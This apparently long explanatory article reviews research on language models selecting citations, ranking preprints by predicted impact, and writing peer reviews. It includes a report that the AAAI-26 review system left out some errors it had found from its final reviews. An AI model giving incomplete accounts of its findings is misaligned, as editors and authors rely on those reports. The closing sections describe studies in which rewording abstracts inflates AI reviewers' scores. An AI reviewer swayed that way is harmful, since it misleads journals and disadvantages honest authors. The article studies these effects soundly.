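The table compares this with the results for six of the eleven models, including those with the highest and lowest figures.

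| Model | Share of citations going to its twelve most-cited papers | Papers it never cited |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 24.3% | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 0 |

The papers that a model never cited are the clearest sign of a consistent preference. A paper has a one in four chance of appearing in a prompt, and a model with no preferences would then cite it about a third of the time. The chance that it would go uncited in all 120 prompts is

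(1 − 1/4 × 1/3)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.00003

or about 3 in 100,000. In 4,000 rounds of random picks, no more than one paper ever went uncited, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never cited 20.

A good reader would also cite some papers more often than random choice would, so these results show that the models had consistent preferences but not that the preferences were mistaken.

### One preference across eleven models

Alemohammad and colleagues measured each model's preference for a paper by comparing how often the model cited it with how often random choice would have. If a model cites a paper in 24 of the 30 prompts where it appears, the rate is 80%, which is 47 percentage points above chance. A paper it cites in only three of 30 prompts is 23 points below chance. The scores were stable, with a reliability between 0.86 and 0.95 (1 would be perfect) when the researchers scored the papers separately on two random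 halves of a model's prompts.

Different models also gave similar scores, with an average correlation of 0.65, or 0.71 after correcting for random error. Models from the same company agreed only modestly more than models from different companies, with correlations averaging 0.77 to 0.83 compared with 0.63 to 0.70.

A single component accounted for 68% to 73% of the variation across models, depending on whether the researchers corrected for random error. The component is a list of 120 scores, one per paper, chosen to match the models' preferences as closely as possible when the list is scaled up or down for each model. If the list gives one paper +20 and another −10, a model that follows it with strong preferences might score them +30 and −15, and one that follows it with weak preferences might score them +10 and −5. The remaining 27% to 32% of the variation comes from preferences particular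 to each model and from chance.

The models also tended to agree on individual papers. In 19% of the cases where a paper appeared in a prompt, none of the eleven models cited it, and in 2.5% all eleven did. If the models had chosen independently, those figures would have been about 1% and 0.0005%. A user who asks a second company's model for suggestions will therefore often miss the same papers.

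Thelwall found similar agreement when models scored health and life sciences articles one at a time. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B both tended to give higher scores to abstracts that mentioned genes, cells or mice, and lower scores to those that mentioned questionnaires or hospitals. Both also tended to score abstracts higher if they used the word "we". Thelwall couldn't tell whether these patterns reflected bias or real differences in quality, and noted that human experts had also given higher scores to articles written in the first person. But the models consistently disagreed on some topics. Gemma gave relatively high scores to machine learning research and GPT-OSS to research on viruses, so at least one must have been biased.

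### Whether experts choose the same papers

The shared preference might be a preference for relevant papers. The prompts asked about knowledge distillation in general, and the models favoured papers about the method itself over papers that applied it to a particular problem. Alemohammad and colleagues built a rough index of this focus from keywords, adding points for words such as "teacher" and "logit" and subtracting them for words such as "video" and "medical". The index correlated with the shared preference at 0.54. The collection also included papers about playing Minecraft and flying through cluttered spaces, which an author could reasonably leave out of a general review.

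To check whether people would make the same choices, the researchers asked eight specialists to pick up to ten papers from the same sets of 30. The specialists' twelve favourite papers got 18.9% of their picks, almost exactly the 18.7% expected from chance. The chance figure is higher than before because there were fewer prompts, so luck had a larger effect. On the same prompts, the models' twelve favourites got 24.5% to 31.9%. The specialists only had to pick papers, while the models also had to write about them, but the models' preferences were just as clear when the researchers asked only for a list.

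Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that the models were not just responding to relevance that any competent reader would see. The evidence for this is weak, because the specialists completed only 53 of the 120 prompts, and one person did 41 of those. Pooling people's choices can also hide their preferences, because one person's favourites may cancel out another's.

The main participant's choices were no more concentrated than chance either. This is surprising, because a specialist who read the abstracts carefully should have favoured some papers consistently, or at least left out the one about Minecraft. But when the researchers scored the papers separately on two halves of the specialists' prompts, the reliability was only 0.03. The specialists may have tailored their choices to each set of papers or chosen hastily. Nobody assessed whether their selections were better than the models'.

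The specialists could also have had a moderate preference that the experiment was too small to detect. The researchers put the upper limit at 7.5% of the average model's preference, but they compared variances, which makes the limit look smaller than it is. Taking square roots shows that the specialists' choices could typically differ from chance by up to 7 percentage points per paper, compared with about 24 for the models.

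A dispute over similar research shows why a human comparison matters. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier study compared these answers with answers to unrelated requests and collected none from people. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request counted as highly similar even when they expressed different ideas, though some of the original effect remained after they allowed for this. Alemohammad and colleagues avoid the problem of unrelated comparisons, because their random picks come from the same papers the model saw, but their human comparison is too weak to settle whether the models' preference is unusual.

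### Mixing models

Using models from several companies can give neglected papers a better chance, but it can't remove a preference that the models share. Alemohammad and colleagues measured the benefit by counting the papers that two reading lists have in common. Two random lists of ten share 0.83 papers on average, and two lists from the same model share about 0.5 more. Dividing the prompts equally among all eleven models removed only 28% of this excess.

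A simple calculation shows why the benefit is so small. Suppose that users are spread evenly across L models with equally strong preferences, and that any two models' preferences have a correlation of c. Two users have a 1/L chance of getting the same model, in which case their lists have the full excess. Otherwise, they have c times the excess. On average,

Share of excess that remains = 1/L + (1 − 1/L) × c

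With c = 0.7, two models leave 85% of the excess and eleven leave 73%, close to the 72% that the researchers measured. Even an unlimited number of such models would leave 70%.

The researchers also searched for the best mixture of models. The one they found used only the three models with the weakest preferences, and it still left 55% of the excess on prompts that weren't used to choose it. The best single model left about 60%, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the models with strong preferences. A smaller excess isn't necessarily better for users, since a model that picked papers at random would have none.

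Taking a vote among models would probably help neglected papers even less, because a vote keeps whatever most of the models agree on. Voting can also do worse than the best single model on questions that have right answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

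Choosing models from different companies doesn't guarantee they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that in a fact-checking experiment, a Google model and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

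Choosing models by testing how differently they behave may work better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reports that groups of models chosen this way settled on the same wrong answer less often, although the models of 20 providers offered little diversity to choose from. Switching models still produces more variety than asking the same one again. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), the average similarity between answers to open-ended requests was 0.86 when they came from one model and 0.75 when they came from different models.

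### Adding papers written by models

Models now write papers as well as choose which ones to cite, so Alemohammad and colleagues repeated the experiment with model-written papers in the pool. They ran twelve rounds with eight OpenAI and Google models, leaving out the Claude models, which kept exceeding the ten-citation limit. After each round, they added the 120 reviews and position pieces the models had written to the pool for the next. By the last round, only 120 of the 1,440 papers were real. The researchers still drew the papers for each prompt at random, so being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again.

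In the first round, the models cited a real paper 33% of the time when it appeared in a prompt. By the last round this rate had risen to 63% on average, and to 92% for one model, while random choice would have kept it near 32% throughout. But a typical prompt in the last round contained only two or three real papers, so their share of all citations fell from 100% to about 16%, which was still twice their share of the pool.

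Part of the rise comes from weaker competition. Suppose a model chooses one paper out of four and is three times as likely to pick a real paper as a model-written one. If all four are real, each has a 25% chance. If only one is real, its chance is 3/(3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50%, even though the model's preference hasn't changed. The researchers compared prompts within the same round and found that each additional real paper in a prompt lowered the others' chances of being cited by 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the model, though for two of the eight models the effect could have been chance.

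Competition can't explain the whole rise. In the second round, when half the pool was real, the models cited real and model-written papers about equally often. The rates diverged only later, as the models cited newer batches of model-written papers less often. In the last round, they cited the first batch 40% of the time and most later batches about 28%. Later batches may have been weaker or more repetitive, but the experiment did not measure their quality.

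The models preferred real papers, whereas the AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gave higher scores to AI-written papers than to human-written ones on the same topics. Human judges did not share the AI reviewers' preference. The two results may differ because of the task. The model-written papers in the citation experiment were reviews and position pieces, and anyone writing another review has good reason to cite the original research instead.

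### Memory or judgement

Alemohammad and colleagues leave open where the shared preference comes from. The models may have absorbed a consensus during training about which papers researchers cite, leaving them with a preference for popular papers that persists without reputation cues. Or they may have arrived at a common judgement of what a citable paper looks like, which they would apply to any abstract, including one they had never seen.

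The researchers first tested whether the preference depended on familiar wording. They had all eleven models rewrite every title and abstract, then gave the new versions to GPT-5 mini. Four of the eleven sets of rewrites removed nearly all the original phrasing while keeping the meaning. GPT-5 mini's preferences on these sets correlated with its original preferences at 0.96 to 1.00.

This shows that the model didn't need the original wording, but it might still have recognised the papers by their ideas. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, models identified junior authors from their abstracts about as accurately as they identified senior ones. The choice of research problem can evidently reveal a lot about who wrote a paper, and rewriting the abstract doesn't change the problem.

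In another test, the researchers gave each title and abstract the invented surname, year and list positions of a different paper. GPT-5 mini's preferences followed the title and abstract almost entirely. The surname and year accounted for about 5% of the variation, and most of that came from the surname, even though surnames had been assigned at random. The test rules out list position as the main explanation, but it can't rule out memory, because a model that has memorised a paper would still identify it under a different surname.

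The results for model-written papers hint that memory matters, since no model could have seen these papers in training. Each model still chose some of them more often than others, but the correlation between models was only 0.20, compared with 0.68 for real papers. A shared judgement of what makes a paper citable should have produced agreement on both. However, the model-written papers may have been too alike to bring out a shared preference. The comparison also works only if all the models chose from the same model-written papers, because otherwise there would be little reason to expect agreement.

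A more direct check would be whether the models favoured the papers with more real citations. Alemohammad and colleagues don't report this, although they used citation counts to select the papers. Niimi found that GPT-4.1, one of the eleven models, begins to recall references at about 90 citations. Some of the papers probably have fewer, so GPT-4.1 may recall only some of them. Researchers could ask each model who really wrote each paper, then check whether it favours the ones it recognises.

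Repeating the experiment with papers published after the models' training would be a stronger test. If the models still agreed, they couldn't be relying on memories of those papers. They might still have learned from older citations that researchers tend to cite work on core methods, and applied that lesson to the new papers. In that case, it would make little practical difference whether their agreement came from an absorbed consensus or a common judgement.

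New papers would also fill the experiment's largest gap, its lack of obscure work. Every paper had at least 50 citations, and all were on one topic. If the models' shared preference comes from memory of the papers, an uncited preprint is at a disadvantage even when names and citation counts are hidden. If it comes from a common judgement, an unknown preprint on a core method could do well, but one on a narrow application might be passed over by every model its author tries.

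## Ranking new preprints by predicted impact

Some systems rank every new paper at a conference or on a preprint server. New papers have few citations, so researchers often train or test these systems on older papers and the citations they later received. Popularity can then shape the ranking even if the model never sees an author's name.

Suppose that the logarithm of a paper's citation count, C, is the sum of its quality q, the size of its audience a, the fame of its authors f, and luck, which averages zero. A model that sees only the text t, and predicts citations as accurately as possible, will estimate

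E(C | t) = E(q | t) + E(a | t) + E(f | t)

Hiding the names doesn't remove the last two terms. An abstract about chatbots suggests a large audience, and one that describes an experiment on thousands of expensive chips suggests a rich and probably well-known laboratory. Training a model to predict citations rewards it for using both clues. Even researchers who use citations only for testing will tend to keep whichever system uses the clues best.

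### Turning pairs into a ranking

In *From Replication to Redesign*, presented at the NeurIPS 2025 machine learning conference, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini compare conference submissions two at a time and choose one to accept. Their prompt covered novelty, significance, clarity, methodology and practical implications, but not citations, which the researchers used only to test the results.

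They compared papers in pairs on the grounds that evaluators are usually more reliable when choosing the better of two items than when scoring each one. For comparison, they also had the model rate papers singly on a scale from 1 to 10. Most got a 6 or a 7, so the ratings did little to tell them apart. To turn the pairwise choices into a ranking, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper i a score θᵢ such that

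P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

The best scores are those that make the observed choices most probable. If paper A beats B in three out of four comparisons, and B beats C just as often, the odds are 3 to 1 each time. The scores then imply that A would beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared A and C.

A small sample of pairs can therefore rank a whole conference. The 7,158 submissions to ICLR 2024 form about 25.6 million pairs. With 1,000 comparisons, most papers were never compared and the ranking was hardly better than chance. Adding comparisons improved the ranking, but the gains slowed after about 100,000, or 28 per paper. Three million comparisons cost only about $1,350.

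The table shows the average number of citations that papers received when different methods chose which ones to accept.

| Method | Average citations |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 8.56 |
| GPT-4o mini, rating papers singly | 11.41 |
| GPT-4o mini, comparing pairs | 20.00 |
| The same, with human reviewers' share of each research area | 18.97 |
| Human reviewers | 19.36 |

The pairwise ranking did as well as human reviewers on this measure, even though the papers that reviewers accepted got extra attention from appearing at the conference, which may have brought them more citations.

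However, the ranking mostly chose different papers from the human reviewers. It accepted 41% of the papers they had accepted, compared with 31% expected from random choice. Of its top 86 papers, 41 had been rejected by reviewers or withdrawn by their authors. Citations can't show whether the reviewers had missed good work or the model had picked papers on popular subjects.

The model's choices lean towards familiar topics. Zhang and colleagues converted each abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how far it was from the most similar abstract at the same conference. The model's top papers had closer neighbours than the human reviewers' top papers at all five conferences, though at two of them chance could explain the difference. The distance reflects how unusual a paper's topic is, so a brilliant solution to a popular problem would still count as unoriginal.

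The model also accepted only 12% of learning theory papers, while reviewers accepted 50%, and it accepted 56% of robotics papers, while reviewers accepted 32%. When the researchers made it accept the same share of each area as the reviewers had, the average citations of its accepted papers fell only from 20.00 to 18.97. Favouring popular areas therefore explains little of its success, but favouring popular topics within an area could still explain some of it, because some topics are much more popular than others.

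The ranking's top papers came from fewer institutions than the human reviewers' top papers, even though the prompt had no field for authors or institutions. At ICLR 2024, ten institutions supplied 37.2% of the ranking's top papers (32 papers), compared with 26.7% of the reviewers' (23 papers). The gap was wider at ICLR 2023, where the shares were 43.8% and 27.0%. Zhang and colleagues say that the system favours prestigious institutions, but these figures measure only how concentrated the top papers were, not the institutions' prestige.

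The model may have responded to topics, writing or expensive experiments that are more common at those institutions, or the institutions' papers may have been better. It may also have recognised some papers even without an author line, as GPT-4o mini did in the audit by Howell and colleagues.

### Training a model to predict citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built 720,341 pairs of arXiv papers and trained several models, which they call Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper in each pair. A model received the two titles, abstracts and publication dates, wrote out its reasoning and chose one paper. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training made rewarded answers more likely.

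The papers in each pair came from the same arXiv subcategory and a similar date. Without this matching, a model could do well just by favoring older papers, which have had longer to collect citations, or papers from fields with higher citation counts. The more-cited paper also had to lead by at least eight citations and at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 20 and 10 citations would qualify, but one with 100 and 80 would not.

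Matching papers on subject and date doesn't remove differences within a subcategory. Machine learning is a single subcategory on arXiv, though some of its topics have thousands of active researchers and others a few dozen. Matching also doesn't remove the effect of the authors' fame. If a paper gets more citations because it comes from a famous laboratory, the training data will still mark it as the right answer, and the model can learn to recognise that laboratory's kind of work.

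The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter version. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers similar to the training set | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
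| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The result for 2025 is good evidence that a model can predict citations from text alone. Accuracy was still 81.4% on papers from the last four months of that year, which the model can't have memorised because they came out after the original model's release. But these pairs were easy to rank, because the more cited paper had at least twice as many citations as the other and led by at least 32 in computer science and physics or 12 in other fields. Two ordinary preprints will usually have much closer citation counts.

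Accuracy was lower on the biology pairs, though their gaps were even larger. The model may have learned preferences that don't carry over well to biology, since 83% of its training pairs came from physics and none came from bioRxiv, the biology preprint server used in this test.

Scientific Judge has learned more than which laboratories are famous. Training improved its accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in two controlled tests. One used 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in each pair linked to the same computer science academic. The other used pairs with very similar abstracts. But the academic could have had a more famous coauthor on one of the papers, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their controls can't remove every bias.

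The last two rows of the table suggest that the model learned about both quality and popularity. Reviewers have read the papers they score, so predicting their scores is some evidence that a model recognises quality. However, the researchers used only papers with very high or very low scores. Online attention is a much weaker sign of quality, and the model predicted it almost as well.

General-purpose models can make these predictions too. GPT-5.4 got 81.6% on the first test with no special training, only a point below Scientific Judge, though it may have already seen some of the papers and how they were received. An assistant asked how good a paper is could therefore answer by predicting its citations.

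Tong and colleagues also used Scientific Judge to reward another model for proposing research ideas. A preference for popular topics could then affect which projects people start as well as which papers they read.

### "The 1%"

QED Science (2026) scored 57,455 preprints submitted to bioRxiv between May 2025 and April 2026, and in June 2026 published a list of the top 574 as "The 1%". The company says it removed identifying information and judged the claims and evidence in each manuscript for originality and validity. Georgetown University's *AI Referee Paper Leaderboard* similarly ranks working papers in finance and economics, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the referee.

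QED presents its score as an early substitute for a journal's approval, though the score doesn't directly forecast citations. Guy Ronen, the company's vice president of product, says in Pulse 2.0's interview *QED Science* that a high score marks a paper as worth reading "as if it already had the prestige-journal stamp". The company also tested the score against a journal ranking based on citations.

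Booeshaghi (2026), in *Does your paper really suck?*, examined those tests. Across 2,879 preprints, the score correlated at 0.63 with the rank of the journal that later published the paper, and the correlation ranged from 0.39 in systems biology to 0.78 in genetics. Booeshaghi argues that this correlation can't validate the score. If journal rank is a good measure of quality, the weak correlation in some fields counts against the score, and if it is a poor measure, agreement with it proves nothing. The second point goes too far, because two imperfect measures that agree probably reflect something in common, though that may include how fashionable a topic is as well as how good the work is.

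In another test, 15 experts considered the 100 pairs of papers on which the score and journal rank disagreed most. QED Science reports that experts sided with its score in 75% of "decisive cases". Spichak (2026), in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?*, gives just over 64% of the 70 cases in which experts were confident. Both figures could be right if, for example, the experts chose QED's paper 45 times, the other paper 15 times and neither 10 times. The results suggest that the score adds something to journal rank where the two differ most, but these extreme cases are weak evidence about ordinary preprints.

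Even a good score would miss most of the best papers when the list is so short. If the score had a correlation of 0.63 with true quality and both followed a bell curve, only about a fifth of the best 1% of papers would make the list. A preprint's absence from "The 1%" is therefore almost no evidence against it.

Models also seem to be better at rough sorting than at fine distinctions. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication peer review*, found that the best model was more than 80% accurate at separating biomedical articles with several expert recommendations from those with none. No model reached 50% accuracy when sorting recommended articles into three grades, where guessing would get 33%.

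In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, Ran Blekhman shares the company's goal of judging work regardless of prestige, but objects that outsiders can't inspect its method and that the company ran its own tests. Blekhman also argues that a single number can't compare neuroscience with plant biology, that authors can't opt out, and that hiring and funding committees may use the list as a filter whatever the company intends.

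Oded Rechavi, a cofounder of QED Science, told Spichak that the code is proprietary. Rechavi also said the score helps researchers who might never publish in prestigious journals, but conceded that the ranking was "provocative" and "not the best way to do it".

### What the list of institutions shows

Blekhman counted the authors' institutions and found Harvard, Stanford, MIT and other famous names at the top. Nine of the top ten were American. Blekhman concludes that the list reproduces the hierarchy it was supposed to replace, because the system learned from experts who belong to that hierarchy. Rechavi replies that prestigious institutions have more money and more established researchers, so they are more likely to produce high-quality work and to post preprints.

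Counting the listed preprints from each institution can't show whether the list favors certain institutions, partly because the count doesn't account for how many preprints each one posted. If one university posts 1,000 preprints and another posts 20, choosing 1% at random would select about ten from the first and usually none from the second. Large research universities would therefore have the highest counts even on a list chosen with no preference.

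Booeshaghi made a better comparison, using the regions that QED's website assigns to each preprint. About 1.1% of all preprints on the site were in the top group, compared with 0.3% of those with an African affiliation (3 of 936) and 0.5% of those with a South American one (11 of 2,215). At the overall rate, the top group would have included about 10 preprints with an African affiliation and 23 with a South American one. None of the three African-affiliated preprints in the group came mainly from African institutions.

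The number of preprints can't explain differences this large, but they could reflect either bias in the score or differences in the papers' quality. Rechavi points out that funding affects what experiments a laboratory can run. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could take preprints with the same score from famous and little-known institutions and have experts rate them without seeing the names. If the experts consistently preferred those from little-known institutions, their scores would be unfairly low.

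QED Science offers its own evidence that size doesn't decide the ranking. The Mathers Foundation, a small funder, supported 32 of the preprints, and nine of them (28.1%) made the list, compared with 2.0% for the US National Institutes of Health. Comparing rates rather than counts avoids the first problem. But a small foundation may give its grants to researchers who are already well known, in which case its high rate wouldn't show how obscure authors fare.

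### What citations record and what they miss

There is a good case for learning from citations, because they publicly record which papers researchers found worth mentioning and combine the judgments of far more people than any review panel. A model trained on the text and citation counts of old papers can also rank a preprint that nobody has cited. This gives an unknown author a better chance of being found than a search engine that sorts by citation count.

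A citation count depends on how many people could have cited the paper. For example, two preprints might appear in arXiv's machine learning subcategory in the same month. One gives a sound method for correcting faulty readings from ocean buoys, a topic on which researchers write 40 papers a year. Ten of those papers use the method. The other preprint makes a minor change to the way developers train chatbots. Researchers write 2,000 papers a year on that topic, and 40 of them cite the preprint in passing.

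After a year the chatbot paper leads by 30 citations, or 75% of its total, so the pair meets the rules for Scientific Judge's training data. The chatbot paper counts as the right answer, and a model that chooses the buoy paper gets no reward. Yet a quarter of the papers on ocean buoys relied on the buoy paper, while hardly anyone working on chatbots needed the chatbot paper. Over thousands of such pairs, a model would learn to rate work on chatbots above work on buoys.

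Dividing citations by the number of papers on the topic would reverse the ranking, with 25% for the buoy paper and 2% for the chatbot paper. But someone would then have to decide which papers belong to a topic. If a very narrow topic has only one later paper, a single citation gives a score of 100%.

Adjustments of this kind would not show whether the buoy method works. The ten citing papers could all have relied on a method with the same undetected error, and training a model to predict their citations would not teach it to detect that error.

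## AI reviews of full papers

An assistant has to read and check the whole paper to find an error that other researchers have missed. The largest test of whether models can do this took place in late 2025 at AAAI-26, a major AI conference.

### One AI review for every paper

The conference added an AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe the system they built for this in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. Each AI review was clearly labeled, gave no score or recommendation, and did not replace a human reviewer.

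The system converted each PDF to text and took the model through five stages: the paper's story (how it sets up its problem), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. The model could run Python code to check the mathematics and experiments, and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and mistakes, and revised it. The whole batch took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

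The model was told to cite only published work from relevant venues when it searched for earlier research. This keeps out unreliable references, but an unpublished preprint would get no credit in a review, even if the same idea appeared there first.

Authors and committee members completed 5,834 questionnaires, each rating a single human or AI review on nine criteria, on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six criteria, including identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61) and thoroughness (0.48). On the other three, respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

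Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found a problem a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 14% of members said it had changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and impact.

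People chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from a model, so enthusiasts may have had too much influence on the results. Authors filled in only 575 of the questionnaires about AI reviews.

Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on opinions, in which a model planted 783 errors, one at a time, in papers from the previous year's conference and they checked whether the reviews caught them. The table compares the full system with a single prompt asking for a review.

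| Where the error was | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All errors | 43% | 64% |

Someone who pastes a paper into a chat window and asks for a review is using something closer to the single prompt. Current models may do better than these figures, though errors planted by a model may be easier to find than errors the authors overlooked. The test also didn't count false alarms.

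The stage that looked for problems of significance caught 53% of those errors, but the final review mentioned only 45%. The system left out some of the errors it had found, perhaps because it misjudged how much they mattered.

### Better feedback than paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with a higher standard than the average conference reviewer. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on academics' drafts before submission to a journal. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality. The sample was 124 manuscripts with 134 human reviews, written between 2019 and 2026.

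Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice. For one review, it had the anonymised paper and the instructions that the human reviewers had received. For the other, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged the reviews, so that no model would assess its own company's work. It ranked the two reviews of each paper overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, and rated each review from 0 to 10. A review won a comparison only if GPT-5.5 preferred it regardless of which review was presented first. Three former journal editors also judged ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing who or what had written them.

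King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the judge and the area. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors preferred it in 26 of their 30 judgments. The AI reviews also contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources. The AAAI-26 respondents had thought AI reviews more error-prone than human ones, but they were rating an older system against different reviewers.

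AI judges may favour AI reviews because of their writing style. The AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in an AI style, and when they compared only reviews of similar length. In a separate test, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that AI judges didn't favour reviews by models from their own family, but it notes that this kind of test can't detect a preference that all the judges share.

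GPT-5.5 also ranked the reviews overall without seeing the manuscripts, so it could not check whether the criticisms were true. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when the researchers gave it the manuscripts too, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. The editors' verdicts are the best evidence that people would share this preference, but they cover only ten pairs.

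Dolan also describes two smaller studies from 2026 with conflicting results. In one, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open*. In the other, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews above human ones on five of seven criteria.

King and Worthington's study is strong evidence that a good model can write better feedback than a well-paid expert. It provides little evidence about how well models reach verdicts on papers, because rapidPeer asks reviewers to help the author revise and tells them not to focus on whether the paper meets a particular journal's standard. The researchers also didn't measure whether the advice led to better papers.

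### Agreement with experts on ratings

The Unjournal is an organisation that pays experts to evaluate and rate working papers in economics and social science. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave 57 of these papers to six models, including GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model received the PDF and the experts' guidelines in a single prompt, then gave the paper a percentile rating on each of seven criteria.

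The best model, GPT-5 Pro, ranked the papers by overall quality, and its ranking matched an expert's at least as well as two experts' rankings matched each other. This is a low standard, because people agree so little about papers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) calculated that a single reviewer's scores had a reliability of 0.327 across 8,655 submissions to ICLR 2025, which means that only about a third of the variation in scores came from differences between papers. The rest came from differences between reviewers and from chance.

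Averaging the scores of several reviewers helps. If one reviewer has a reliability of r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The ICLR papers had 4.05 reviewers on average, which gives their average scores a reliability of 0.66. The highest correlation that even a perfect judge could reach with reviewer scores is the square root of their reliability, which is 0.57 for one reviewer and 0.81 for the average of about four. A model that agrees with one expert as well as another expert does could therefore still be far from a perfect judge.

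Klotzbücher and colleagues also found that models used too little of the scale. Suppose experts put three papers at the 30th, 60th and 90th percentiles, and a model puts them at the 65th, 70th and 75th. The order is right, so measures of rank agreement won't detect the problem, but someone who asks about the first paper alone would conclude that it is above average. People who ask an assistant about a single preprint are therefore the most likely to be misled.

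The models also varied in how many of the experts' specific concerns they found. The Unjournal publishes its evaluations, so some models may have seen a few of them in training. Klotzbücher and colleagues plan to avoid this by testing models on papers that the experts haven't evaluated yet.

### How much of the text affects the score

A model can produce a plausible rating without reading much. In *Are We There Yet?*, Ye, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave AI reviewers only the titles of some ICLR papers. On average, these title-only submissions scored at least as high as 42% of the full papers. A competent reviewer would have said there was nothing to review, but the models seem to have inferred a typical paper from each title and given it a typical score.

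Nobody appears to have repeated this test on the models of 2026. These models can use the full text, since no system could have caught 64% of the planted errors at AAAI-26 from titles alone. But they might still rate a paper they hadn't received, which matters when a paywall or a failed download leaves an assistant with only a title and abstract.

Other evidence suggests that the abstract has too much influence even when the model has the whole paper. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, reworded the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers and left the other 96.5% of the text alone. Scores rose by a statistically significant amount for about 38% of the papers. Among those papers, the average rise on a ten-point scale was 1.31 points from Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 from GPT 5.4 Mini. If the other papers' scores didn't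 change, the average rise across all 80 would be about 0.5 points from Gemini and 0.3 from GPT.

The models' scores for soundness also rose, although the methods and results were the same. A reviewer judging soundness from the experiments would have had no reason to change that score.

Some newer models seem less sensitive to wording. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) reports new scores for papers that originally scored 3, after a model reworded them to present their evidence more or less favourably.

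| Reviewer | Less favourable wording | More favourable wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.00 | 5.09 | 1.09 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.37 | 3.80 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.14 | 3.14 | 0.00 |

Even the less favourable versions scored above 3. Chance explains part of this, because some papers with an unusually low score will do better on any second attempt. The difference between the two versions therefore measures the effect of wording better than the rise from 3 does. Claude's result could mean that it judged the evidence itself, or only that it almost always gave these papers a 3.

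*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* suggests a reason full texts haven't brought models' scores closer to experts' scores. The extra pages contain more of the authors' arguments for their work, which may make a model more positive without improving its judgment.

*AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that AI reviews pay too much attention to supplementary material, which human reviewers often don't have to read. It recommends giving criticisms of this material appropriate weight, and warns authors against cutting their appendices in response. A model that criticises page 40 has evidently processed more than the abstract, but it may treat the point as no less important than one about the main experiment.

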